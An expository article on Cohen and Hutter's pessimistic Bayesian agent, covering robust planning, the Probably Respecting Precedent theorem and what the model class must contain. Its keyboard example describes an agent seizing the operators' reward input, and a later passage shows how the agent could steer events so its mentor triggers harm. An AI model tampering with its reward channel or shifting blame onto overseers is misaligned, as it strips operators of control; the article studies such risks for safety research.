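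When the estimates are decent, robust planning can give up fairly little reward. In Iyengar's simulations on randomly generated stopping problems, the robust plan at 95% confidence earned about 15% less than the ordinary plan when the estimates were exactly right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. The two plans differed in only a few states, which probably explains the small loss. Iyengar calls these results preliminary, and they concern errors in estimated probabilities, which are much milder than a failure nobody has seen.

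### One worst model, or a new one at each step

When a plan has several steps, "the worst case over the set" can mean either that the planner picks one worst model for the whole plan or that it picks the worst model again at every step.

Suppose the town has a second well, and a crew will close it for repairs on either Monday or Tuesday. The second well supplies 1 when open and 0 when closed, and the old well always supplies 0.4. The agent's plausible set has one model for each possible closing day, and the agent adds up the two days' rewards without discounting. Under the "test" plan below, the agent uses the second well on Monday. On Tuesday it uses the second well again if that well was closed on Monday, and goes back to the old well otherwise.

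| Plan | Crew comes Monday | Crew comes Tuesday | One worst model | New worst model each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old well both days | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

The planner gets the 0 in the last column by combining Monday from one model with Tuesday from the other. In that combination, the crew closes the second well on both days, which doesn't happen in any model in the set.

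A set is rectangular if every such combination is already in it, so that what happens at one step places no limit on what can happen at another. Iyengar shows that, for rectangular sets, planning for the worst case works much like ordinary planning. The planner starts at the last step and works backwards, using

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_p\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

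where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s.

Without rectangularity the problem can be much harder. Even finding the worst case of one fixed plan can be NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that a single unknown world fixed at the outset and a set of possibilities at every transition can pose different problems. In *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li and Shapiro (2023) study the connections between the two formulations, which they call "static" and "game".

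Whether the worst case should stay fixed or be allowed to change on each visit depends on the world. Iyengar gives the example of routing traffic. By the time a driver returns to a junction, conditions may have changed, so it is reasonable to let the worst case change too. In a fast data network, a packet may return before anything has changed, so assuming a new worst case on every visit is too pessimistic.

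Cohen and Hutter define their agent as judging a whole plan by a single worst model. The algorithm in their Appendix B instead takes a new minimum at each step of its look-ahead. It also keeps using the same plausible set after an imagined observation has ruled out some of the models in it. They present the algorithm as a close approximation of the policy, with an error ε that comes from cutting off the planning horizon. But in the well example the algorithm and the definition choose different actions on Monday, and a longer horizon would not remove the difference. The algorithm never scores a plan higher than the definition does, so it errs towards caution, but they prove their results about earning reward for the agent as defined, not for the algorithm.

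Dropping refuted models during the look-ahead would solve the well problem, because Monday's result shows which day the crew chose, but it would not always be enough. We can test it by adding a bet to an example from Iyengar, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is green. If it is, the agent wins, and if not, the agent bets on red or blue. The agent gives equal weight to two models, one in which the 60 balls are all green and one in which they are all blue, and β is 0.9.

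Before the draw, planning to bet on blue gives a two-thirds chance of winning in both models. Planning to bet on red guarantees a win in the all-green model but gives only a one-third chance in the all-blue model, so the agent plans to bet on blue. It then learns that the ball is not green. The weights become 1/4 for all-green and 3/4 for all-blue, so both models stay in the set. In the all-green model, the ball must now be red, so a bet on blue is sure to lose. A bet on red has at least a one-third chance of winning in either model. The agent therefore switches to red, the plan whose worst case before the draw was only a one-third chance of winning.

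Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The agent foresaw the news and had a plan for it, then dropped the plan when the news came. Cohen and Hutter's agent can do this because it solves the problem again at every timestep. Their safety result applies to each action as the agent takes it, so the result does not depend on the agent keeping to a plan.

A planner that takes a new worst model at each step avoids the reversal. Working backwards, it sees that it will bet on red and scores its prospects at one third from the start. The plan to bet on blue wins two times in three in both models, but the planner scores it 0 by combining "the ball is never green" from one model with "the ball is never blue" from the other. As Iyengar notes, this amounts to using a separate copy of the urn at each step. Rectangularity makes the agent consistent, but it may also make the agent prepare for a world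 that it does not believe possible.

### Plans that toss a coin

Suppose *left* gives a reward of 1 and *right* gives 0 in one plausible model, and the rewards are reversed in the other. Either action alone has a worst-case expected reward of 0. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss raises this to 0.5, because the expected reward is then 0.5 in both models.

Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic plans because, they say, one of these is always optimal. This is true with only one model, because a randomized plan's value is an average of the values of deterministic plans, at least one of which must do as well as the average. With several models, a randomized plan can be better than every deterministic one, as the coin shows. Deterministic plans are still sufficient for the step-by-step algorithm, where the worst model can differ for each action, so mixing the actions provides no protection.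 Iyengar proves that they are sufficient in his rectangular setting for the same reason.

How much the agent loses by refusing to randomize depends on whether it can learn from its first choice. Grand-Clément analyses a repeated version in which the right choice pays 1 every second step and the first result reveals which model is true. With a discount factor of 0.9, and without rescaling values to lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case totals are as follows:

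- 2.37 for tossing a coin every time;
- 3.84 for picking an action outright the first time, then using what it revealed;
- 4.29 for tossing a coin the first time, then using what it revealed.

Learning matters much more than randomizing here, but only because the agent can recover from its first mistake. Excluding randomized plans also helps the safety proof, because a plan that causes a disaster only some of the time can have a worst-case value above 0.

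### Does the probability of the worst case matter?

John Harsanyi made the classic objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a reply to John Rawls's use of the rule in political philosophy. In his example, you live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which has a tiny chance of crashing. Because the worst case of going to Chicago is death, the maximin choice is the New York job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought it irrational to base one's behaviour entirely on such unlikely events. He recommended maximizing expected utility, which weights a crash by its probability.

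The pessimism level β partly addresses this. A model too improbable to enter the plausible set has no effect on the agent, which is why the agent with β = 0.95 takes the new action in the three-model example. The pessimistic value can also sensibly be read as a floor. Grand-Clément includes, as an exercise, the result that the probability of a robust plan earning at least its worst-case return is no lower than the probability that the set contains the true model. By the agent's own beliefs, the set contains the true model with probability more than β. In the example, the agent with β = 0.95 is 98% sure that the new action is worth at least 0.8.

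The filter selects models by weight alone, though, so the agent can ignore a serious risk or give up a lot to avoid a trivial one. At β = 0.95, it ignores a 2% chance of ruin. At β = 0.9999, the set may contain one model with weight 0.9999, in which a new action is worth 0.9, and another with weight 0.0001, in which it is worth 0.59. If the familiar action is worth 0.6 in both, the agent chooses it, giving up an almost certain gain of 0.3 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 0.01. Harsanyi's complaint applies here too, and it matters in practice because protection against an unprecedented event usually requires a β very close to 1.

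The agent's choice also depends on whether a risk is split across models or contained in one. Suppose a single model replaces the three, and in it the new action is worth 0.9, 0.8 or 0 with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The expected value is still 0.874, but the agent now takes the new action at every β, because the 2% is the probability of an outcome within one model rather than the probability of a model. Harsanyi would treat the two cases the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory allows a person to treat them differently, and many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. That defence of treating them differently is weaker for this agent, because it has assigned a probability to every model and is choosing not to use it.

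A follower of Harsanyi could make an agent cautious by changing the scale of the rewards. If a familiar action is worth 0.98, a successful new one 1 and ruin 0, an agent that maximizes expected reward refuses the new action whenever the chance of ruin is above 2%. This does not require a list of possible disasters, and the agent still takes probabilities into account. But the designer has to decide in advance how much risk of ruin to accept for a given gain, and the agent will take any smaller risk. With maximin, the designer instead decides which models are too improbable to consider. Both decisions look hard, and maximin's is not obviously easier.

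### An agent unsure what its reward measures

Cohen and Hutter give an informal example in which the worst case matters even at a moderate β. Human operators judge an agent's work and type its reward into a computer. The agent has one hypothesis that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and another that it depends on which keys are pressed. Both normally predict the same rewards, because the operators type rewards that match their satisfaction, but they predict different rewards if the agent takes over the keyboard.

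Suppose the agent gives the keys hypothesis a weight of 0.8 and the satisfaction hypothesis a weight of 0.2. Ordinary service is worth 0.7 under both. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 if only the keys count, but 0.1 if satisfaction counts, since the operators would be appalled. An agent that uses the weighted average values seizing the keyboard at 0.82, so it attempts it. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.8 or above has both hypotheses in its set, so it values seizing the keyboard at 0.1 at most and continues ordinary service.

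An ordinary Bayesian agent might also try the keyboard briefly to find out which hypothesis is true, and then change its strategy. The pessimistic agent has little reason to do this, because the experiment helps only if the keys hypothesis is true. Under the satisfaction hypothesis, it annoys the operators and gains nothing.

In the post introducing Cohen and Hutter's work, Cohen guesses that this kind of good behaviour needs a much lower β than the formal guarantee against an event such as everyone dying. That seems plausible, since "the reward tracks what my operators think of me" is a simple hypothesis that could keep a substantial weight. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter, and they say the worrying half of the argument should be taken more seriously than the reassuring half.

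The reassurance also depends on the plausible models all predicting that ordinary service is safe. Cohen expects the mentor's demonstrations to make the agent's leading models roughly accurate about the effects of normal actions. But demonstrations cannot rule out a model in which an intruder will seize the keyboard next year and enter zeros forever unless the agent seizes it first. If that model had enough weight to enter the set, ordinary service could have a worse worst case than the takeover, and an agent following maximin would then seize the keyboard.

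## The guarantee against causing an unprecedented event

The example of the intruder at the keyboard shows that planning for the worst case does not always favour familiar behaviour. Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that, for any event E that meets their conditions, setting β close enough to 1 makes it unlikely that the agent will ever cause the first occurrence of E.

They call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Write μ for the true world and w(μ) for its prior weight. Then

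$$P\left[\text{the agent never makes } E \text{ happen for the first time}\right] \ge 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $c_E$ is the prior weight of the event model divided by w(μ). The event model copies the true world but gives zero reward forever once E happens. The statement in the brackets means that at every timestep t, if E has not happened before t, then either E does not happen at t or the mentor chose the action at t.

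The probability is over randomness in the true world, the mentor's choices and the agent's random decisions to defer. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it does not weaken as the number of steps grows. The theorem assumes realizability and that the model class contains the copy that stops giving reward. The second assumption holds if E is easy enough to detect, where what counts as easy depends on how the designer builds the class.

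### A copy of the world that stops paying

Cohen and Hutter write this copy as $\mu_E$. Until E happens, $\mu_E$ gives every observation and reward the same probability as the true world does. Once an action makes E happen, it predicts a reward of 0 at that step and every later one.

The pump example contains such a pair. Suppose the pipe is sound, and E is "somebody presses *boost*". The weak-pipe model makes the same predictions as the sound-pipe model about *normal* and predicts zero reward forever after *boost*, so it is $\mu_E$. Its prior weight is 0.30 and the true model's is 0.50, so $c_E$ is 0.6. Pressing *boost* would do no harm in this world, but the theorem still applies because its proof does not assume that E is bad.

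Until E happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of μ and $\mu_E$ by the same factor at every step. For any history $h_{<t}$ in which E has not happened,

$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t}).$$

After three *normal* steps the two weights are 0.36 and 0.61, and their ratio is still 0.6. So $\mu_E$ can lose weight only when the true model does. By the martingale bound on the true model's weight, the chance that this weight ever falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$. If it never falls that far, the weight of $\mu_E$ stays above $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ stays in the plausible set until E happens.

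If a plan's next action would cause E, then under $\mu_E$ every reward from that action onwards is 0, so the plan is worth 0. Rewards are never negative, so no other model can value the plan lower, and its pessimistic value is 0. If some other plan has a pessimistic value above 0, the agent prefers that plan. If no plan does, the agent's rules make it defer to the mentor. Either way, the agent does not cause E itself.

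The size of the reward makes no difference. If *boost* gave a reward of 1 in every other model and *normal* gave only 0.001, the agent would still press *normal*.

A high β also changes what the agent does about the intruder. Let E be "somebody takes over the keyboard", and suppose $\mu_E$ is in the plausible set. The takeover is then worth 0. Ordinary service earns a year of rewards before the intruder arrives, so the agent continues it. If ordinary service is also worth 0 under another plausible model, the agent defers.

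### Why the plan must not toss a coin

A deterministic plan fixes the agent's next action, and that action determines whether E happens at that step. The proof relies on this to conclude that the plan is worth exactly 0 under $\mu_E$.

A plan that only risks E can be worth much more. Suppose the plausible set contains the weak-pipe model and a failing-pump model in which *normal* is worth 0.25 and *boost* is worth 1. A randomized plan could pick an action at random at the start and then repeat it forever.

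| Plan | Value if the pipe is weak | Value if the pump is failing | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Normal* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *Boost* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Boost* with probability 0.2, otherwise *normal* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent restricted to the first two plans presses *normal*. If it could also choose the third, it would, and it would then press *boost* with probability 1/5 even though $\mu_E$ is in its set. The theorem therefore depends on restricting the agent to deterministic plans. This step of the proof doesn't apply to an approximation of the agent that samples its actions from a distribution.

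### How close to 1 the pessimism level must be

To keep the failure chance at or below δ, the designer can set

$$1-\beta = \delta\, c_E\, w(\mu).$$

Suppose δ is 1%, the true world has a prior weight of 0.001, and $c_E$ is 0.01. Then 1 − β must be 10⁻⁷, so β is 0.9999999. At β = 0.95, the theorem's lower bound would be −4,999, which guarantees nothing.

The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. Keeping the two factors separate is useful because experience affects them differently. An initial period of mentor-led actions can raise $w(\mu)$ considerably, which is why Cohen and Hutter call this factor "less of a bother than it appears". If the weight rises from 0.001 to 0.5, 1 − β can be 500 times larger, at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

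The same experience does not change $c_E$, because the true world and its copy predict the mentor's record equally well unless the mentor causes E. In the post that introduces Cohen and Hutter's work, Cohen notes that a more complex event requires a higher β. For example, suppose the prior halves for each extra bit in a model's description, and detecting E takes 20 extra bits, which is less than three typed characters. Then $c_E$ is about one in a million. Even with w(μ) at 0.5, a 1% failure chance requires 1 − β to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

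These values of β are sufficient but may be higher than necessary. In the pump example with a sound pipe, the formula gives β = 0.997 for a 1% failure chance, but β = 0.625 is enough because it keeps the weak-pipe model in the set for as long as everyone presses *normal*. A designer who does not know the true world has to guess both factors in the formula and cannot calculate how much lower β could safely be.

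### One pessimism level for many events

Cohen and Hutter state the theorem for one event at a time, which might suggest that the failure chances add up across events. If they did, there would be no guarantee for 10,000 feared events with a 1% failure chance each.

Their proof gives a better result. The protection against every event fails in the same way, when the true model loses too much weight. Choose a floor c, and suppose the true model's weight never falls to (1 − β)/c or below. Then for every event with $c_E \ge c$, the copy $\mu_E$ has a weight above 1 − β until that event happens, so all these copies are in the plausible set together. With probability at least

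$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes any of these events for the first time. With w(μ) = 0.001 and c = 0.01, setting 1 − β to 10⁻⁷ gives a 1% failure chance for the whole collection. The designer doesn't need a list of the events or even their number.

The agent's weights do limit that number. Each distinct copy has at least c times the true model's weight, and all the weights sum to 1, so at most

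$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{1}{w(\mu)}-1\right)$$

distinct copies can meet the floor. That allows 99,900 copies when w(μ) is 0.001 and c is 0.01, but only 100 when w(μ) is 0.5. This also limits what mentor-led experience can achieve. If more than 100 such copies are still standing, the true model's weight cannot reach 0.5, however much data the agent has. To get there, some of the events have to happen, so that their copies are refuted.

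Most of the events above the floor will be harmless. *safety cases for pessimism*, a later informal post, mentions the hypothesis that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If a model of this kind has enough weight, the agent will not take a Tuesday ferry until somebody else has. The post proposes adding training data showing that some courses of action are fine. In the 2020 design, the mentor supplies this evidence by acting. Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to make people confident in its safety.

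### What the mentor would never do

Cohen and Hutter call one corollary of the theorem "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". Let E be the set of histories whose last action has probability zero under the mentor's policy. The mentor cannot make this event happen, and the agent probably never makes it happen first, so it probably never happens. The probability that it never happens approaches 1 as β approaches 1. This again requires that E be easy enough to detect, which is a substantial condition when the mentor is a person and E depends on what that person would never do.

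"Never" in the corollary means a probability of exactly zero, so the corollary doesn't cover a wrong key that a tired operator has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing. The theorem can cover some of these slips. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and let E contain every action whose probability under the mentor's policy is below one in a million. If the mentor acts at most 1,000 times, the chance that the mentor ever causes E is below 10 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000, or 1%. If we allow another 1% for the agent, the probability that E never happens is at least 98%.

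*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase for a different method, which penalizes an agent for departing from a trusted policy. The penalty, called KL regularization, is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the trusted policy rules out. If the trusted policy were exactly the mentor's, the corollary would follow automatically. The pessimistic agent is not given the mentor's policy and can learn about it only from the mentor's actions.

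A second corollary concerns the agent's motives. An event is instrumentally useful to an agent if it helps the agent get what it ultimately wants, which here is reward. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some future situation, a plan that causes the event at that moment has a value above 0. They prove that, with at least the probability in the theorem, an event that has not yet happened is not useful in this sense to the pessimistic agent. They call this result fairly trivial because it uses the same copy $\mu_E$, but they think it matters to people who worry about the incentives of artificial agents.

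The corollary adds to the theorem, which does not rule out that the agent might work towards E and stop only at the last step. With γ = 0.9, a plan to press *normal* ten times and then *boost* is worth 0.33 today if the pipe is weak. All of that value comes from the ten *normal* steps, and pressing *normal* forever is worth 0.5. The agent therefore gains nothing, by its own pessimistic estimate, from arranging to press *boost* later.

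This argument uses the agent's present plausible set to judge future situations, and the definition covers every conceivable future. Some futures contain evidence so misleading that the true model and its copy would both drop out of the set. If the agent judged such a future with the set it would have by then, it might come to value E. Such futures are improbable when β is high, but they exist, so the corollary is safest read as a claim about what the agent values now.

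### What counts as a precedent

The theorem stops applying to an event once the event has happened. Suppose the mentor presses *boost* and the pump yields 1. The weak-pipe model predicted 0 with certainty, so its weight drops to zero and it no longer gives *boost* a worst case of 0. Rohin Shah, replying to Cohen's post, gives the example of a big red button. With high probability, the agent will not press the button unless it has seen the mentor press it.

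One safe press of the button does not make every later press precedented, because events can be more or less specific. "Somebody presses the button while people are in the building" may still be unprecedented after the mentor has pressed the button in an empty one. That event has its own copy of the true world, which the earlier press does not refute. But a more specific event usually takes longer to describe and has a smaller $c_E$, so its copy may have too little weight to enter the plausible set. An agent with a fixed β therefore avoids unprecedented events only down to a certain level of detail.

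This matters most for harms that happen regularly in a milder form. If some customers lose water every week, the theorem does not cover the event "a customer loses water". The events "more than half the town loses water" and "the pipe bursts for a second time" may still be unprecedented. The designer does not have to name either event, but β has to be high enough for each event's $c_E$.

Only events in the agent's own history count as precedents. A burst pipe in a neighbouring town is not a precedent for the agent bursting a pipe in its own town, even if the agent has read about it. The guarantee therefore also covers disasters that are familiar to everyone but have not happened since the agent started.

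### When the mentor goes first

The theorem makes an exception for actions the mentor chooses. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) includes this condition in its statement of the guarantee, which covers novel events "that a mentor would never cause". In the 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter suggest that we might trust a mentor not to wander into a complicated disaster even if the mentor could not recognize one developing. That seems reasonable if the mentor starts from an ordinary situation, but the agent may have changed the situation before it defers to the mentor.

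An example that Cohen and Hutter give for another purpose shows how this can happen. A mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at any β, the long-run share of heads in the agent's history stays above one half. They conclude that no level of pessimism makes the agent indistinguishable from its mentor. Suppose an observer compares two hypotheses, a fair coin and a coin slightly biased towards heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. E would have only a small chance of ever happening if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it happens with probability 1 if the supposed bias is small enough.

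The theorem makes the agent unlikely to cause E when β is close to 1. If the model class is rich enough to include the observer's calculation, this is compatible with the result above only if the mentor usually causes E. The agent chooses heads often enough to bring the observer close to 99%, but avoids the toss that would reach it. It still sometimes defers to the mentor, whose fair coin eventually lands heads when one more head is enough to cause E.

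A suspicious run of heads has no terrible consequences, but in the pump example the agent might let the pressure build until the mentor's next routine press bursts the pipe. The agent has little reason to avoid this, because it values each plan as if it will carry out every step itself. It therefore ignores the risk that the mentor will take over and do something that used to be safe.

### Harm that arrives later

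An event happens at the moment of an action, but the action's damage may come later. Suppose the pump has a third setting, *divert*, which the mentor has used safely in summer. It gives a reward of 0.9 per step while the pipe holds. In January, switching to *divert* has a 30% chance of bursting the pipe overnight, and a pipe that survives the first night is safe after that. Let E be "somebody takes an action when the pipe has burst". Assume the agent has an accurate model of these risks and no plausible model adds a further penalty specific to using *divert* in winter.

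With γ = 0.99, the value of *divert* under $\mu_E$ is

$$0.01\times 0.9 + 0.99\times 0.7\times 0.9 \approx 0.63.$$

*Normal* is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses *divert*. The chance of E lowers the plan's value, but not to 0, because E does not happen at the moment the agent acts. If the pipe bursts overnight, every action the next morning belongs to E. Every plan is then worth 0 under $\mu_E$, so the agent defers. The mentor formally makes E happen, so the theorem's guarantee holds even though the town has no water.

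Failing to act can do the same kind of harm. Suppose the pipe will burst tonight unless somebody presses *drain*, which nobody has ever pressed. With a high β, the plausible set may contain the model in which pressing *drain* ends all reward, which gives *drain* a pessimistic value of 0. *Normal* yields a reward of 0.5 today and nothing afterwards, so its value is 0.005. So unless the agent defers, it prefers *normal*.

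Doing nothing is an action in this framework, so "somebody presses *normal* when only *drain* can save the pipe" is also an event. If the plausible set also contains the copy of the true world for that event, *normal* is worth 0 as well. The agent then defers, and the outcome depends on whether the mentor knows to press *drain*.

Cohen's general repair for delayed harm is to apply the theorem to E′ instead of E, where E′ is "the agent takes an action which eventually causes E with probability at least p". E′ happens as soon as the agent takes the dangerous action. In the January case, if p is 10% and only bursts before the next morning count, switching to *divert* is an instance of E′, because its risk is 30%. If $\mu_{E'}$ is in the plausible set, *divert* has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent refuses it. The mentor's use of *divert* in summer is not a precedent if its risk then was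 below 10%.

The guarantee does not cover actions whose risk is below the threshold p. An action with a 9% risk of a burst does not belong to E′, yet taking it once a month gives a 68% chance of at least one burst in a year. Lowering p extends the guarantee to more actions, but only until p reaches the level of risk that the mentor has already taken. If the mentor's routine work once carried a 0.1% risk of a burst, E′ has already happened for any p up to 0.1%, and the theorem no longer applies to it.

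An event defined by what an action "eventually" causes also needs a deadline or a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Every pipe eventually bursts, so without either, almost any action might count, and the first one would set the precedent. Cohen's example of an event worth avoiding is "Everyone is probably about to be dead", where "probably" sets a threshold and "about to" sets a rough deadline.

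The other drawback is complexity. Checking whether the pipe has burst means looking at the history, while checking whether it probably will burst means forecasting what the true world does next for every action the agent considers. Cohen warns that E′ may therefore lie outside a complexity class that contains E. If it does, the model class may not contain $\mu_{E'}$, and raising β will not help.

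If the prior depends only on the length of a model's program, E′ need not have a much smaller weight than E, because the program for E′ can make its forecasts with the copy of the true world it already contains. Running time is probably the bigger obstacle. If the deadline is distant, the forecasts must also predict the agent's later actions, which the agent chooses by reasoning over the entire model class. A program that simulates all this would probably take longer to run than any model in the class. Forecasting what would happen if the mentor took over after the action avoids that problem, but the action may be less dangerous if the mentor takes over than if the agent continues.

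## What the class of world-models must contain

The safety theorem covers an event only if the model class contains a copy of the true world that stops giving reward once that event happens. A designer who doesn't know the true world cannot look for this copy directly, so Cohen and Hutter choose a class large enough that it must contain the copy. The class has to be countable and include such a copy for every event of concern, and the true world must have positive prior weight.

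### What each assumption supports

A set is countable if someone could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out, even if the list never ends. Computer programs are countable because each one is a finite text, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not. Cohen and Hutter think that requiring a countable class is a minor restriction, because the semicomputable world-models, roughly those that some program can simulate, form a countable class. They consider this class large enough that assuming it contains the true environment is innocuous.

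The restriction comes from the prior. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 100 models can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and only countably many can have positive weight. Suppose the pump works at each step with an unknown probability p, and the designer spreads belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. Each value, including the true one, then has weight 0. The agent has no heaviest model to put at the top of its list, and the safety bound would require dividing by zero.

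The agent might still learn p. Bengio and colleagues note that their proof that the posterior converges on the truth fails for uncountable classes. But for smooth families with finitely many parameters, they cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows how fast the posterior narrows around the true value. Countability therefore seems to be needed more for the proof than for learning. A designer who wants the safety theorem to apply can restrict p to a fine grid, but then has to assume that the true value lies on it.

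Cohen and Hutter's main results all assume that the true environment has positive prior weight. This includes the safety theorem, the lemma about agreement among the plausible models, and the results about earning as much reward as the mentor. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0, these results no longer apply. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so the weight stays at 0 whatever the agent sees.

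The third condition, closure, supports only the safety results. If the pipe in the pump example is sound and the weak-pipe model is removed from the class, the true model is still in the class and the agent still learns to predict its own future. But after 12 *normal* steps that each give a reward of 0.5, the sound-pipe model has more than 0.9999 of the weight, so even an agent with β = 0.9999 plans with that model alone and presses *boost*. A higher β only delays this, because no remaining model predicts that *boost* will end the reward.

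Closure matters less when the disaster destroys the reward. If the pipe is weak, the true world already gives a reward of 0 forever after *boost*, so it serves as its own copy and c_E is 1. (Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, which rules out exactly 0, but a reward of 0.001 would deter the agent almost as well.) The class needs the extra copies for harms that leave the reward intact, such as a pump setting that keeps every tap running while it poisons the water.

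### Worlds that a program can simulate in time

Cohen and Hutter make the class of world-models closed by including every world-model that a program can compute within given limits on time and memory. This uses the idea of a complexity class from computer science, which is a set of problems that a computer can solve within a limit that depends on the size of the input. The best-known complexity class, P, contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. Searching a log for the word "burst" is in P because the time grows in proportion to the length of the log. A program that tries every combination of n on-off switches needs 2ⁿ steps, which outgrows every polynomial.

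The designer picks a collection F of time limits and a collection G of memory limits. A world-model's program receives the agent's actions and random bits, and it must output each observation and reward before it reads the next action. The model belongs to the class if, for some $f$ in F and $g$ in G, the program has used fewer than $f(t)$ steps in total and less than $g(t)$ memory by the time it produces its $t$th output.

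To simulate the copy $\mu_E$, a program simulates the true world and also tests, at every step, whether the latest action has made E happen. These tests add up, so each one has to be cheaper than the limit on the whole program. Cohen and Hutter require the test at step $k$ to take at most $f'(k)/k$ steps, for some $f'$ in F. If $f'(k)/k$ never falls as $k$ grows, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{f'(k)}{k}\;\le\; t\cdot\frac{f'(t)}{t}=f'(t).$$

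The copy therefore needs at most $f(t)+f'(t)$ steps. Cohen and Hutter assume that the sum of two limits in F is also in F, so the copy is in the class. They also assume that F contains every linear limit, which lets them raise $f'$ where necessary to keep $f'(k)/k$ from falling. The same reasoning applies to memory, but without dividing by t, because the program can reuse the memory after each test.

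Suppose that simulating the true world for t timesteps takes t² steps of computation.

| Cost of the test at timestep k | All tests up to timestep 1,000 | Growth of the copy's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| k | about 500,000 | t² |
| k² | about 334 million | t³ |
| 2ᵏ | about 2 × 10³⁰¹ | exponential |

If the designer allows every polynomial limit, the class contains the copies with the first two tests but not the one with the exponential test. Dividing by t excludes no polynomial-time test in this case, because k², for example, is k³/k and the designer allows k³. Under tighter limits, the division does exclude some. If the designer allows only multiples of t², a test that takes k² steps brings the total to t³ and excludes the copy. If the designer allows only multiples of t, each test must finish in a constant number of steps, too few to reread the history.

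This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The event "somebody presses *boost* for the hundredth time" takes longer and longer to check from scratch, but a program that keeps a running count does very little work at each step. Cohen and Hutter note that their theorem holds for any class that contains the required copies.

A polynomial limit also restricts only how fast the amount of computation grows, not how large it is. A world that takes 10⁵⁰ steps of computation for each of the agent's timesteps takes 10⁵⁰ × t steps over t timesteps, which is linear in t. The class could therefore plausibly contain a model of something as complicated as a town, but no real computer could run that model.

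### What the prior charges for an event

Closure guarantees the copy some prior weight, but that weight may be tiny. A program for $\mu_E$ can consist of the program for the true world, a test for E and an instruction to output zero reward after E happens. If the test and instruction add b bits, c_E is about $2^{-b}$ under the usual prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit. The last column below gives the value of 1 − β that keeps the failure chance at 1% if mentor-led experience has raised the true model's weight to 0.5.

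| Extra bits | c_E | Required 1 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

With 50 extra bits, β is so close to 1 that the standard number format on most computers would round it to exactly 1, so the designer would have to store 1 − β instead. Fifty bits is about six typed characters, and a test for "more than half the town has lost water" would probably need more. But the test may need fewer bits than it seems to, because it can reuse parts of the program for the true world, such as a routine that already tracks which households have water.

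The size of c_E also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-character command for "a household has no water", the copy for that event needs few extra bits. In another language it might need hundreds. Cohen and colleagues say in the imitation paper that there are no clear criteria for choosing a language. The lengths of a program's shortest versions in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can easily run to thousands of bits, so this bound doesn't narrow down c_E much. A designer could choose a language in which human harms have short descriptions. That seems sensible, but the designer would then have to do some of the work of describing bad outcomes that the theorem was supposed to avoid.

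A better proof might not remove this dependence on the prior. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives some evidence for this, although it studies a different quantity: the prediction error of an agent that plans with a weighted average of computable models and whose actions determine which situations it has to predict. The bound on that error contains a factor that depends on prior weight, and for one such average, the error really is of this order in infinitely many computable environments. Requiring the models to be computable does not remove the factor, though it disappears if nothing in the relevant histories distinguishes the environments. These results do not show that c_E has to appear in the safety bound.

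### Larger classes and thinner priors

Covering more events means dividing the prior among more models. Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 possible worlds and wants protection against 20 events. Adding one copy of each world per event brings the class to 21,000 models. With equal weights, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷. But one of the copies might be the true world, in which case the class also needs copies of the copies, which stop giving reward when either of two events happens. Including a copy for every combination of events can give each world 2²⁰ versions, for a total of about a billion models. The required 1 − β then falls to about 10⁻¹¹.

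The amount of computation required also rises. There are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and the agent has to run a program over its whole history to find that program's posterior weight. Cohen and Hutter accept that they cannot ensure a tractable posterior with so few assumptions, and say their agent is tractable only when the class is very simple. Cohen and colleagues call a restriction to linear-time programs only "marginally more practical". In his thesis, Cohen says his idealized pessimistic agent and imitator both need more efficient ways of quantifying uncertainty.

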